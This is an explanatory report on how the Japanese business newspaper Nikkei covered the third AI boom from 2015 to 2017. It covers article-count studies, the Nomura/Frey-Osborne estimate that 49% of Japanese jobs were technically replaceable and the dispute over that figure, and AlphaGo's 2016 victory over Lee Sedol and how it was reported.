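# Nikkei's coverage of Japan's third AI boom, 2015 to 2017

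## Nikkei and the growth of its AI reporting

The Nihon Keizai Shimbun, or Nikkei, is Japan's main business newspaper, a national daily that also covers general news. Its core readers work in business, finance and government. Artificial intelligence became one of its leading subjects between 2015 and 2017, a period Japanese writers call the third AI boom. It covered an estimate that 49% of Japanese workers hold jobs machines could do, AlphaGo's victories over top players of the board game Go, and the first Japanese guidelines for AI developers and researchers.

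Nikkei owns the Financial Times. The Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026), a survey of the country's media, reports that Nikkei has 1.25 million print subscribers and, including affiliated titles, 1.21 million digital subscribers. Its print readership is smaller than that of the Yomiuri Shimbun, a general daily with a circulation of nearly 6 million, but it has about four times as many digital subscribers as the Asahi Shimbun, the other large general paper. Newspaper sales have been falling for a long time, so Nikkei probably had more print readers during the boom.

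During the boom the company also published Nikkei Asian Review (now Nikkei Asia), an English-language weekly and website for readers outside Japan. It ran translations of some of the daily's articles alongside its own reporting on the region. Its articles show what foreign readers were offered, which may differ from what the daily's readers in Japan saw. The counts below cover only Nikkei's Japanese-language articles. Much of that archive is behind a paywall. A search on the website brings up headlines and short summaries, but reading the full text usually requires a subscription or access to the company's database, Nikkei Telecom.

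### Three booms

For the purpose of judging a newspaper, a boom is the amount people write and read about a subject in a given period. Kawashima's (2021) chapter on how Japanese newspapers have treated AI, robots and cyborgs, *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢*, compares the booms in this sense, as social moods rather than stages of technology. Public attention can grow without any technical progress, or fail to grow when there is some.

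Growth in coverage could reflect fear of AI as well as enthusiasm for it. In July 2016, Kumon and Hagi described both in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to see AI"): great hopes for the new techniques and a fear of losing intellectual work to machines. The government's IT promotion agency, IPA, complained in the foreword to its white paper *AI白書 2017* (2017) that AI was in the media almost every day and that misunderstanding had spread along with the coverage. Some people thought AI could answer anything, and others recoiled from it as a threat to their jobs.

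Histories of AI usually count three booms. *第 3次 AI ブームと企業における AI の活用* ("The third AI boom and the use of AI in companies"), by the management scholar Nasuno (2021), dates the first from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Programs then relied on search and logical inference, which could solve mazes and puzzles but not real problems without clear rules. The second boom, in the 1980s, centred on expert systems, programs that held the knowledge of specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, asked questions about a patient with a blood infection, identified the bacterium and chose an antibiotic. It did better than ordinary doctors but not as well as specialists. But getting knowledge out of experts was slow and expensive, the rules began to contradict one another, and there was too much common sense knowledge to write down. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018) gives similar dates for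 the first two booms in the United States.

Deep learning set off the third AI boom. In older forms of machine learning, a person had to choose which features of the data the program should look at, a skill that took years of experience. Deep learning uses a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and the network learns which features matter as a result. The idea was old, but it needed fast computers and large sets of labelled examples. In 2012 a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used deep learning to win an international image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

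Japan had a large part in the second boom. In 1982 the trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project. Its technical goal was new computer technology for handling knowledge, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Gaines recalled in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the plan, announced in 1981, came as a shock abroad and that Western research soon changed course to match it. Hwang (1992) reported from Korea, in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, that the government closed the project in June 1992 and promised to make all its results public.

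Hisatoshi Kabata revisited the press coverage of the project in the November 2017 issue of *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), as part of a special feature on how the mass media see AI. In Kawashima's summary, Kabata argues that the project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was trying to build a machine that could carry out many logical inferences in parallel, but the ministry and the press described a computer with eyes, ears and a mouth that would think like a person. According to the same summary, officials exaggerated to win their budget, and journalists uncritically adopted their language and simplified it further for readers. The summary criticises the mass media in general and does not single out Nikkei. In 1996, four years after the project ended, the Information Processing Society of Japan's journal still ran an article about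 the institute at the project's centre, ICOT, titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?*

### Counting articles

To see how far newspapers followed these three waves, Kawashima searched the databases of Nikkei, Asahi and Yomiuri for articles from 1956 onwards containing the term 人工知能 (*jinkō chinō*, "artificial intelligence"). He left out regional pages because the databases began including them at different dates. He ran the search on 30 June 2020 and doubled that year's count to estimate the full-year figure.

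Newspapers barely covered the first AI boom. Kawashima found almost no articles from the 1950s to the 1970s, although researchers were active in the field. The perceptron, an ancestor of deep learning, dates from 1958. The robot cartoon *Astro Boy* drew large television audiences in the 1960s, but newspapers mostly wrote about it as part of the rise of animation. They also didn't cover the late-1960s arguments about the limits of AI.

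Substantial coverage of AI began in the mid-1980s, when all three papers wrote more about it and Nikkei's article count rose most. On 29 December 1984, Nikkei ran an article headlined, in rough translation, "AI moves quickly toward practical use", which also discussed the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The number of articles began to fall around 1989 and stayed low until 2012. IBM's chess victory over the world champion in 1997 and Sony's robot dog in 1999 made little difference. The number rose steeply from 2014, far exceeding its 1980s level, and peaked in 2018.

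Kawashima's figures for articles on robots and cyborgs help explain why Nikkei led the other two papers in AI coverage. Nikkei's articles on robots jumped in 1982, when factories were installing them, while the two general papers showed no such jump. Nikkei published the fewest articles of the three on cyborgs, which had no obvious business use. The paper seems to cover a technology more when its journalists can see companies making or saving money with it, which suggests that its interest in AI reflects Japanese business as much as computer science.

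The third boom was larger than the second, but its ideas were not all new. Kawashima (2016), in *Change over time in the discourse on artificial intelligence*, analysed the wording of articles from the same three newspapers with correspondence analysis, a statistical method that shows which words are associated with which periods. Each period had its own vocabulary, but arguments similar to those of the third boom had already appeared in the second. Some of the ideas are older still. The 2021 chapter mentions a 1960 book, edited under the supervision of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, that predicted driverless cars, electronic housekeepers and AI in the courts.

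Japanese newspapers often introduce the subject as 人工知能（AI）, and journalists can drop the long form once readers know the abbreviation. Kawashima's single-term count would then fall even if coverage did not. Nasuno searched Nikkei's own website for "AI" instead in January 2021, which provides a useful check.

| Year | Articles using "AI" on Nikkei's website |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 574 |
| 2016 | 2,106 |
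| 2017 | 4,110 |
| 2018 | 5,662 |
| 2019 | 5,546 |
| 2020 | 5,099 |

The count grew sevenfold between 2015 and 2017 and peaked in the same year as Kawashima's. The two searches miss different articles but show a boom of the same shape. Its exact size remains uncertain because the counts depend heavily on the search terms.

### The front page

Tanioka's *AI Boom Analysis Using Time Series Data in Word Embeddings*, a study from Tokushima University, used about 45,000 articles from the front page of Nikkei's morning edition between 2000 and 2018, so it would miss any coverage that ran only on the inside pages. Tanioka used a language model to select words related to "artificial intelligence" instead of choosing search terms by hand.

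The model, word2vec, turns each word into a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. It learns them from a large collection of Japanese web pages, in such a way that words used in similar surroundings receive similar lists. The similarity of two words *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer relation. "Robot" scored 0.63 against "artificial intelligence", "computer" 0.61, "AI" 0.60 and "machine learning" 0.58. The closest match, at 0.72, was a common misspelling of the Japanese term. Tanioka set the cutoff at 0.55, which excluded "human" at 0.52. Ten words above the cutoff, including "artificial intelligence" itself, appeared on the front page, and he counted how often each occurred in each year.

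Total front-page mentions fell until about 2004 because "computer", which made up 72% of them in 2000, appeared less often. The total then stayed flat through 2013, even after Hinton's victory. "Robot" began to rise around 2014, followed by "AI" and "artificial intelligence", and "machine learning" first appeared in 2015. The two terms for AI rose sharply from 2016, and by 2018 they and "robot" accounted for 94% of all mentions. Tanioka concludes that the turning point came around 2012, but his front-page figures fit 2014 better, about two years after the technical breakthrough.

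Neither Japanese term for deep learning is among the hundred words the model ranked closest to "artificial intelligence", so the chart has no separate line for the technique behind the boom. Tanioka also counted occurrences of words, while Kawashima and Nasuno counted articles. One long article can add a dozen occurrences, and each use of 人工知能（AI） counts toward two of the ten words. This double counting may account for some of the steep rise after 2016, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because Nasuno's count of articles also rose sharply in the same years.

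Tanioka noticed that Nikkei's AI coverage grew much faster than Google searches for the same subject. He argues that this happened because AI had begun to attract notice as a new source of labour and the Japanese economy reacted. His evidence is that the trade ministry was publishing forecasts of lost and new jobs at the time, in 2016. He did not test whether the front-page articles were about work.

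### What the articles were about

Hirasawa, Kasai, Hayashi and colleagues collected 804 Nikkei articles from 2017 with AI in the headline and sorted them into 22 topics for *ディープラーニング（深層学習）を中心とする第3世代型人工知能の限界を探る調査研究* (May 2018), a report on the limits of deep learning. Their counts give a rough picture of Nikkei's AI coverage that year. The largest group, with 196 articles, was a mix of commentary, columns and company results. Another 103 articles were about work, including replacing staff, saving labour and making offices more efficient. Smart speakers and speech recognition had 67 articles, financial technology 53, medicine and care 48, and self-driving vehicles 32. Despite the excitement over AlphaGo, only 20 articles were about Go and the Japanese chess game shogi.

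Work was thus the largest subject, which gives some support to Tanioka's guess. But it accounted for only about one headline in eight, and the articles come from one year and from the whole paper, not just its front page. Nikkei's journalists were writing about AI in nearly every industry they covered. Many of those articles, such as the 37 on inspecting infrastructure, may also reflect a desire to replace workers, but sorting them by topic cannot show whether they do.

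The team then rated each use of AI in the articles on three scales: what the AI dealt with (from natural and mechanical systems to human behaviour and values), how sophisticated the technique was (from simple control devices to deep learning), and how far it had been developed (from basic science to a product already competing in the market). Seventeen people shared the work, partly as a training exercise, and reviewed one another's ratings to keep them consistent. The results still depend on their judgement of what a short news article described.

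Product development was the most common stage of work described in Nikkei's AI articles, and very few covered basic research. Articles on self-driving vehicles and board games were exceptions, since many described systems still in trials. Among the team's other sources, articles in JSAI's journal leaned towards basic research, and projects funded by NEDO, a state research agency, leaned towards applied research. Nikkei also covered ordinary machine learning slightly more often than deep learning.

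The articles often did not make clear how finished a system was. The raters could not determine the stage of development in 53% of the articles on smart speakers. Nasuno similarly complains that the media in general label very different techniques "AI" and leave readers to imagine the rest. In a government survey of March 2016, 27% of Japanese workers pictured AI as technology that gives a computer a self or feelings, the second most common answer. Newspapers may not have caused this, as films and comics had portrayed AI this way for much longer.

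Far fewer companies used AI than the news coverage suggested. In 2018, when the article counts peaked, a Cabinet Office survey that Nasuno cites found that just under 11% of companies used AI. He suspects the difference arose because news reports also covered plans and trials, some of which later failed.

The article counts do not measure Nikkei's tone, which has to be judged by reading the articles. An article warning of mass unemployment counts the same as one celebrating a new chatbot. In *AIを取り巻く現状とその進展*, a set of slides on the state of AI, Nakanishi (2017) examined content more directly by comparing the words that accompany "artificial intelligence" in research papers, press releases, blogs and online media, but he did not include newspapers.

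### After the peak

Tanioka ended by warning that the third boom might end as the second had. He placed it at the top of the "hype cycle", the consulting firm Gartner's curve on which inflated expectations give way to disappointment. On Nasuno's figures, the number of articles fell by 2% in 2019 and 8% in 2020, which still left almost nine times as many as in 2015. But after the second boom, coverage had stayed low for more than twenty years. In *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, an essay on fears of AI in a government policy journal, Kurihara saw the third boom calming down without the "winter" that had followed the other two, as the technology spread steadily through society.

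AI has since become an issue within the newspaper business. Under its newsroom rules, Nikkei now tells readers when it has used AI in reporting. In April 2026 it published interviews with the heads of Yomiuri and Asahi. *The Real Questions Behind "Putting It All on AI"*, an article about AI in Japanese journalism, says the interviews caused a far bigger stir online than anything from the old media had in a long time.

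## What the 49% estimate meant and how Nikkei presented it

Work was the largest subject in Nikkei's AI articles of 2017. By then, Japanese readers had an estimate of how many workers AI could replace, published on 2 December 2015 by Nomura Research Institute (NRI), a Tokyo consultancy. NRI and two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, had calculated that AI and robots would be able to do the jobs of about 49% of Japan's workers in 10 to 20 years. NRI titled the release *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* (2015), roughly "49% of Japan's working population to become replaceable by AI and robots". The estimate was narrower than a forecast of mass unemployment, though many readers could take it for one.

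### From 70 labels to 601 occupations

The method comes from Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of the United States, *The Future of Employment*. Kitahara (2018) explains it step by step in *AI等の技術が労働市場に与える影響に関する内外の研究動向について*, a research review for a Cabinet Office institute.

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, an American database of what each occupation requires. At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers read the descriptions and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of a job, given enough data. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt sure about. They considered 37 automatable, including cashiers, bus drivers and paralegals, and 33 not automatable, including doctors, lawyers and fashion designers.

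The two authors then named three things computers did badly: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative thinking, and dealing with people. They matched these to nine measures in the database, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and described each occupation by its nine scores.

A statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, extended the 70 labels to the other occupations. It rests on the assumption that occupations with similar scores are similarly easy to automate. The version that performed best measures the similarity of two occupations with scores *x* and *x′* as

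*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−|*x* − *x′*|² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The value is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart, so a labelled occupation mostly affects the results of its near neighbours. Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained the model on some of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. They then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and counted the workers in those that scored 0.7 or more. The result was 47% of American employment.

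For Japan, NRI replaced the American database with a 2012 survey by a government labour institute, which had collected at least 30 questionnaires for each of 601 occupations. NRI kept most of Oxford's labels, dropped two occupations with no close Japanese counterpart, including casino dealers, and added motorway toll collectors as automatable. The model used the ten of the survey's 30 characteristics that best predicted the labels. Knowledge of the arts and humanities and skill with people ranked near the top.

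In slides for a government hearing in December 2017, NRI gave the model's accuracy as 98.9%. This figure is the model's AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled safe. A high score therefore means that the model had learned the experts' opinions well, whether or not those opinions were right.

NRI published two lists of 100 occupations each, ordered by the Japanese syllabary rather than by probability. The exposed list includes general office clerks, bank tellers, taxi and train drivers, supermarket staff, security guards, building cleaners, customs brokers and newspaper deliverers. The safe list includes surgeons, primary school teachers, hairdressers, bartenders, film directors, management consultants, magazine editors and broadcast reporters.

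NRI found almost no correlation (−0.16) between an occupation's average wage and its probability of automation, whereas Frey and Osborne had found that better-paid jobs in the United States were much safer. This was arguably more important to Nikkei's readers, many of them well-paid office workers, than the headline.

NRI compared the 49% with 47% for the United States and 35% for Britain. Yumi Wakao of NRI told The Christian Science Monitor that Britain scored lower because machines there had already taken over much of the data entry that people still did in Japan. The two-point gap with the United States means little, because NRI counted occupations with a probability of 66% or more, while the American study used a cut-off of 70%. The higher cut-off would have lowered the Japanese figure or left it unchanged. Kitahara, who says NRI's threshold was also 70%, suspects that the American and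 Japanese results are close mainly because the two studies used similar methods.

Other researchers used the same basic approach and got different results for Japan. In 2017 David, a French researcher, changed some of the labels and the algorithm and got about 55%. Hamaguchi and Kondo applied the American probabilities directly to Japanese occupations and got about 66%. An estimate of "49%" is therefore far more precise than the method allows.

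### Replaceable, replaced, unemployed

An occupation is technically replaceable if a computer could probably do all of its work, regardless of cost, the law or the demand for labour. NRI explained most of this in a note to the release, saying that it had ignored the labour market and other social conditions and had not examined jobs in which a computer could do only part of the work. The word "technically" appears in the release's first subheading but not in its title.

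For an employer to replace a worker, a machine also has to cost less or do the job better, the law has to permit it, and customers have to accept it. NRI's slides use vending machines and self-service tills to show how acceptance can vary. Automating a job does not always make somebody unemployed, because a company can move staff to other work or leave posts empty as people retire, which is easier in a country with a shrinking workforce.

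NRI used 66% to mean the probability that a computer could do a whole job, but an Associated Press report carried by the South China Morning Post described it as the share of a job's tasks that machines could do. The same report put the number of people in the 601 occupations at 42.8 million, so 49% would be about 21 million workers.

An invented economy of 100 workers shows what a headline of this kind counts:

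| Workers | Probability that a computer can do the job | Counted at a 66% threshold | Expected number replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| **100** | | **50** | **67** |

The headline figure would be 50%. But if the probabilities are sound, we should expect computers to be able to do the jobs of 67 workers. The headline figure is lower because it excludes the 30 workers in the middle, who also have a real chance of being replaceable. With a threshold of 0.6, it would rise to 80% without any change in the jobs.

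The table is also based on the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Suppose only half of the first group do work that a computer could take over completely, while the others spend part of the day calming angry customers. The headline figure then falls to 25%. Much of the later dispute over the 49% is about this assumption.

### Frey and Osborne in Nikkei

Frey and Osborne presented the estimate to Nikkei's readers themselves in an opinion article. The English text is titled *The Great Escape: How Workforce Automation is the Answer to Japan's Secular Stagnation*. Secular stagnation is a long period of weak growth that an economy does not recover from on its own.

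Frey and Osborne's argument starts from Japan's ageing population. A quarter of the population was already 65 or older, and the share would reach 40% by 2060, according to a government report. With fewer workers, output shrinks unless each produces more, but Japanese productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1990. Frey and Osborne considered large-scale immigration unlikely and saw little progress in bringing more women into work. They blamed the slowdown partly on the slow adoption of computers in services. Few new firms were being founded, banks kept failing firms alive, strong job security discouraged labour-saving investment, and software engineers were scarce.

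They concluded from this that Japan had automated too little. Unemployment stood at 3.3% and vacancies were at their highest in 23 years, so machines could fill vacant jobs instead of displacing workers. They pointed to Komatsu's driverless construction vehicles, a bank's robot receptionist that spoke 19 languages and a hotel in Nagasaki run largely by robots.

The optimism depended on workers getting training in creative, social and technical skills so they could move into safer jobs. Otherwise, inequality could grow in Japan, which had so far kept it low. Japan would also need new companies to create new jobs. Among the world's biggest spenders on research, half of the American firms were founded after 1975, compared with only 2% of the Japanese ones. Frey and Osborne warned that without new companies, automation on this scale could leave people short of work.

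The article treats the 49% as an opportunity, which fits the purpose NRI gave in its release, to study how AI and robots might make up for a labour shortage. It explains the number less well. Frey and Osborne call the jobs "automatable" and write of "potential", but they do not mention the threshold, the 70 hand-made labels or the factors the estimate left out. They also assume that machines would help where workers were scarce. However, NRI noted in slides from January 2022 that the occupations most short of staff, especially in health care, are hard to automate.

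The article's publication date in Nikkei is unclear. Frey and Osborne wrote that the Japanese study would appear "next month", which dates the draft to about November 2015, but Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking lists it as an "Op-ed for Nikkei" dated 1 March 2016. If it ran in November, Nikkei's readers learned of the 49% estimate before NRI announced it, whereas by March they had probably already seen the figure presented less optimistically.

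Web searches turn up no Nikkei news report on the release from December 2015, so public evidence doesn't show whether Nikkei's reporters kept the word "technically". An opinion article by the researchers who made the estimate doesn't show how the newsroom reported it.

### The dispute over the number

The most influential challenge came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn in a 2016 working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that machines usually take over individual tasks, seldom whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. The American study had put bookkeeping clerks' risk of automation at 98%, yet many of them deal with other people face to face. Using an international survey in which people described their own work, they estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD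 countries.

They then analyzed the same survey data by occupation, and the results clustered at the two extremes, much as Frey and Osborne's had. When they analyzed the data by individual, the results moved to the middle and very few remained above 70%. The gap therefore comes largely from the unit of analysis. This comparison is the best evidence that the 49% is too high as a count of fully replaceable jobs.

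But the 9% also depends on the threshold. In 2018 Nedelkoska and Quintini refined the method with more detailed data and found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%, and another 32% had one between 50% and 70%. The total of 46% is close to the original figure, though most of those jobs would change greatly rather than disappear. Kitahara also notes that the 2016 paper matched occupations less exactly because it had to fit the 70 labelled ones into much broader categories. According to the 2016 paper, even 9% might be too high, because its estimate too left out the practical hurdles to adoption and the creation of new jobs. The labour ministry's *技術革新が労働に与える影響について（先行研究）*, a comparison of such forecasts, records these omissions.

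Frey told the New Statesman that he did not think the OECD's study improved on his, and that his group had raised a problem with the organisation and received no answer. He also complained that people had misunderstood his own study by confusing jobs at risk of automation with jobs that would actually be automated.

In July 2019, Nikkei published *ＡＩと雇用（下） 業務高度化通じ競争力向上* ("AI and employment, part two: becoming more competitive through more advanced work") by Isamu Yamamoto, a labour economist at Keio University. Yamamoto warned against taking Frey and Osborne's result at face value. He wrote that it assumed everyone in an occupation did the same tasks, and that using data on individual workers lowered the figure to around 10%. The labels used for the forecast were also experts' subjective guesses, so refining the statistics could not make it accurate. He added that whether a company bought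 AI would depend on its price and on whether the people who had to use it agreed.

Yamamoto suggested looking at companies that already used AI. Some used it to read and grade job applications, for example, but kept their personnel staff, who spent more time on difficult cases and on meeting applicants. In a survey of about 10,000 workers, those whose workplaces had adopted AI reported less repetitive work and more satisfying jobs, while workers without AI expected it to make their jobs less satisfying. These results are encouraging, but the satisfied users would not have included anyone who had lost a job to AI and left. Yamamoto saw danger for temporary and part-time workers, whose jobs contained about 25% more routine work than those of regular employees.

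His article appeared three and a half years after the release, though he had made several of his criticisms earlier, at the labour ministry hearing on 5 December 2017 where NRI showed its slides. Research had lagged behind the news. Yamamoto (2019), in *本書の問題意識と概要*, counted a tenfold rise in Nikkei's morning-edition articles on AI between 2014 and 2016, while academic writing on AI's economic effects grew by little more than half.

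According to the ministry's summary of the hearing, NRI's consultant Ueda called the 49% the technical potential for complete replacement, "so to speak a maximum", and said that the real figure would be far lower. NRI had aimed to move the Japanese debate away from claims that AI was useless or all-powerful and towards particular occupations. NRI had made the same point about the figure in the week of the release, when Wakao told Vice that it was "only a hypothetical technical calculation". But NRI did not put "technically" in the release's title, as it could have done to encourage a careful debate.

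"Maximum" is also only partly right. Cost, law and public reluctance can only reduce the number of workers within the 49% whom machines replace. But the 49% excludes occupations below the threshold, and some of those may prove replaceable too, as the 30 workers in the middle of the table show. The estimate also sets no limit on what computers could do after its 20-year period.

By January 2022, NRI had reversed its framing of the estimate, writing in its slides that automation could rescue *only* 49% of the workforce as Japan was running out of workers. The calculation and its threshold had not changed.

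### Testing a claim about 2025 to 2035

The estimate was for 10 to 20 years ahead, or December 2025 to December 2035. Employment data alone cannot test it, because NRI did not forecast that half of Japan's workers would lose their jobs by then. If taxi drivers are still working in 2035, driverless taxis may not work, or they may be expensive, illegal or unpopular. A fall in the number of bank tellers would not confirm the estimate, since banks also close branches when customers move away.

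To test the estimates properly, researchers would take the occupations NRI scored at around 90% and check whether a machine somewhere could do the whole job in about nine out of ten of them. Scores of 90% imply about one failure in ten, so only a much higher failure rate would show that the model was overconfident.

Some forecasts made during the boom did cover employment. The trade ministry combined models of the economy, industries and occupations to estimate that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer people in work in 2030 than in 2015 if it did nothing, and 1.61 million fewer if it reformed. The labour force would shrink by about 2.25 million in that time, so workers would become scarcer in the reform case. MIC's 2017 report also expected new jobs as well as losses. The trade ministry's numbers can be checked against data for 2030 in a way that NRI's cannot.

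Two Japanese estimates from 2026 separate software from machines that do physical work, known as physical AI. Tamura, Yamaguchi, Nitta and colleagues (2026) at the Daiwa Institute of Research, in *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？*, put 22% of workers in occupations that generative AI can easily replace and another 12% in occupations exposed to physical AI. For the second group, they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, score job descriptions. Its scores are not obviously more reliable than the subjective judgements made at the Oxford workshop.

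They then simulated what would happen to these workers. In the fastest-adoption scenario, unemployment in the exposed occupations rises by only about 40,000 over ten years, while total unemployment, 1.76 million in 2024, falls slightly. Wages in the exposed occupations fall by 0.4% to 0.6% a year. Workers in the model cannot move from exposed to safe occupations, so the results are rough, but they show how a third of workers could hold replaceable jobs without mass unemployment.

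Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* ("Whose jobs will AI take?"), asked whether AI could make up for Japan's falling population. He calculated for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute that, without AI, Japan would be 15.7 million workers short in 2050, compared with 2025. If both software and physical AI spread fully, it would have a surplus of 13.4 million. The difference follows from his assumption that the two kinds of AI could eventually replace 40% of labour on average. He did not count any new work that AI might create.

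Hoshino's ranking of occupations differs more from the 2015 estimates than his totals do. Frey and Osborne had told Nikkei's readers that software developers, judges and high school teachers were at low risk. Hoshino ranks all three among the 50 occupations most exposed to software AI, along with doctors and journalists. He ranks building cleaners, whom NRI had listed as replaceable, among the 50 least exposed to it. His results also suggest that automation will not fill the worst labor shortages. Even with physical AI, Japan would be short of 610,000 workers in care homes and similar institutions in 2050.

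## AlphaGo's 2016 wins in Nikkei

Three months after NRI released its estimate of what computers might be able to do by 2035, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which experts had expected to take another ten years. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other.

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo. In the early hours of 28 January 2016, Japanese time, DeepMind announced in the journal *Nature* that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. No program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start.

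The score made AlphaGo's win look slightly more one-sided than it was. Ito and Muramatsu (2016), who ran a computer Go tournament at Japan's University of Electro-Communications, pointed out in *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* ("Computer Go using deep learning") that the two sides had played ten games, of which Fan won two. DeepMind counted only the five it had designated as official beforehand and did not publish the moves of the others. Professionals disagreed about how good AlphaGo was. Experts in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* thought that its next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, might still beat it.

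Lee was 33 and had won 18 world titles. According to The Japan Times, he predicted a complete victory before playing AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March for a prize of 1 million dollars. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, by DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016), recorded the games as they happened. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. Lee won the fourth after AlphaGo answered his brilliant 78th move with a mistake. The fifth was close until the end, but Lee resigned after 280 moves, making the final score 4–1.

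### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go programs already used tree search, which explores possible continuations, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on. The tree is far too large to explore completely, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide the search. As Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains, a policy network cut down the number of moves to consider, and a value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. At each step the search followed the move with the highest value of

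*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of the continuations explored so far through that move, *P* is the probability the policy network assigns to it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, but a move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search keeps returning to it only if the results are good.

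DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games between strong amateurs, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against versions of itself and learned from the results. Within a day it was beating the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind used this copy to generate another 30 million positions with known winners, and trained the value network on those. In actual play, the original policy network proposed the moves, rather than the stronger copy.

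The value network surprised Ito and Muramatsu most. A chess program can estimate roughly who is ahead by counting pieces, but a Go stone's value depends on the stones around it, and moving one stone can change the whole position. Specialists had considered it almost hopeless to reduce such a position to a number. In March 2015 the best programs could beat Cho Chikun, a leading Japanese professional, with a handicap of four stones but not with three. From that gap, experts estimated that it would take about ten more years for a program to win an even game. Some warning came in 2014 and 2015, when several research groups published networks that predicted professionals' moves well, but nobody had yet built one that judged positions.

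### Three meanings of "AI beats human"

A headline about the match could mean that a program had beaten a champion at Go, that its learning method would work on other problems, or that machines were overtaking human intelligence. The match is good evidence only for the first of these claims.

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee is a small sample. If two players are equally strong, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games (6 of the 32 possible win-loss sequences). The score therefore does not prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, but it does rule out the belief that programs were still several stones weaker than professionals, since Lee would then have won almost every game. Lee was also no longer the top player, having lost a five-game final in January 2016 to Ke Jie, the Chinese number one. AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in May 2017, which removed most of the remaining doubt.

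After the match, Google argued that AlphaGo's methods were general and could help with problems from climate change to diagnosing disease. It had some evidence for this, since programs using similar techniques had learned to play Atari video games, and deep networks already recognised images and speech in Google's products. But the match did not test the argument, and Go suits this way of learning unusually well. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero also taught itself chess and shogi, which share these features, but few companies have problems like these.

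The match gave the least support to the idea that machines were overtaking human intelligence, because AlphaGo could only play Go. The idea was still easy to read into the result. A Japan Times editorial said the result underlined the possibility of machine intelligence catching up with ours and eventually surpassing it. Ito and Muramatsu had written before the match that if Lee lost, people would have to admit that computers had surpassed humans. They clearly meant at Go, but the sentence is alarming without its context. Google wrote that it was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

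A fiction prize that Nikkei sponsors offers a comparison from the same months. According to *囲碁の「酷」と人智の「魔」* (Xia Gang and Xia Bing, 2016), a long essay on Go and AI in a Ritsumeikan University journal, the prize received four very short stories written partly by AI, and more than one passed the first round of judging. One came from a team under Hitoshi Matsubara, who had also led a project to beat professionals at shogi. Humans had done about 80% of the work on that story and the computer 20%, and it was eliminated in the second of three rounds.

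### Nikkei after the match

Nikkei reported AlphaGo's win in the first game on 9 March, the day it was played. The match was still undecided, so one game could support little more than a claim about Go.

Nikkei soon covered AI in a field closer to its readers' work. Xia and Xia summarise several of its articles from that spring about computers in finance. These articles show what Nikkei's reporters thought AI was good for, but not what position the newspaper took on the match, since none of them is an editorial.

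On 5 April Nikkei ran a front-page article in a series on new forces in the markets. In the headline, Nikkei called AI a "veteran trader" and told readers that their opponent was now a machine. Goldman Sachs's fund management arm was using AI to read up to a million analysts' reports a year, and lowered its view of a share when the reports contained many negative phrases, such as "worsening results". Nikkei also mentioned Virtu Financial, an American trading firm that had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

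These examples illustrate the claim that AI works on practical problems. The Goldman Sachs example fits well, since no human team could read a million reports. Virtu is a weaker example because it earned its money largely by trading very fast, which does not require a program that learns. It also published its figure in March 2014, two years before the match in Seoul. Neither firm was using AlphaGo's combination of networks and search. The headline went further than the examples by suggesting that the age of human traders was over. This was a claim about replacing one skilled occupation, like those NRI had made about hundreds, and it fell well short of claiming that machines would overtake human intelligence.

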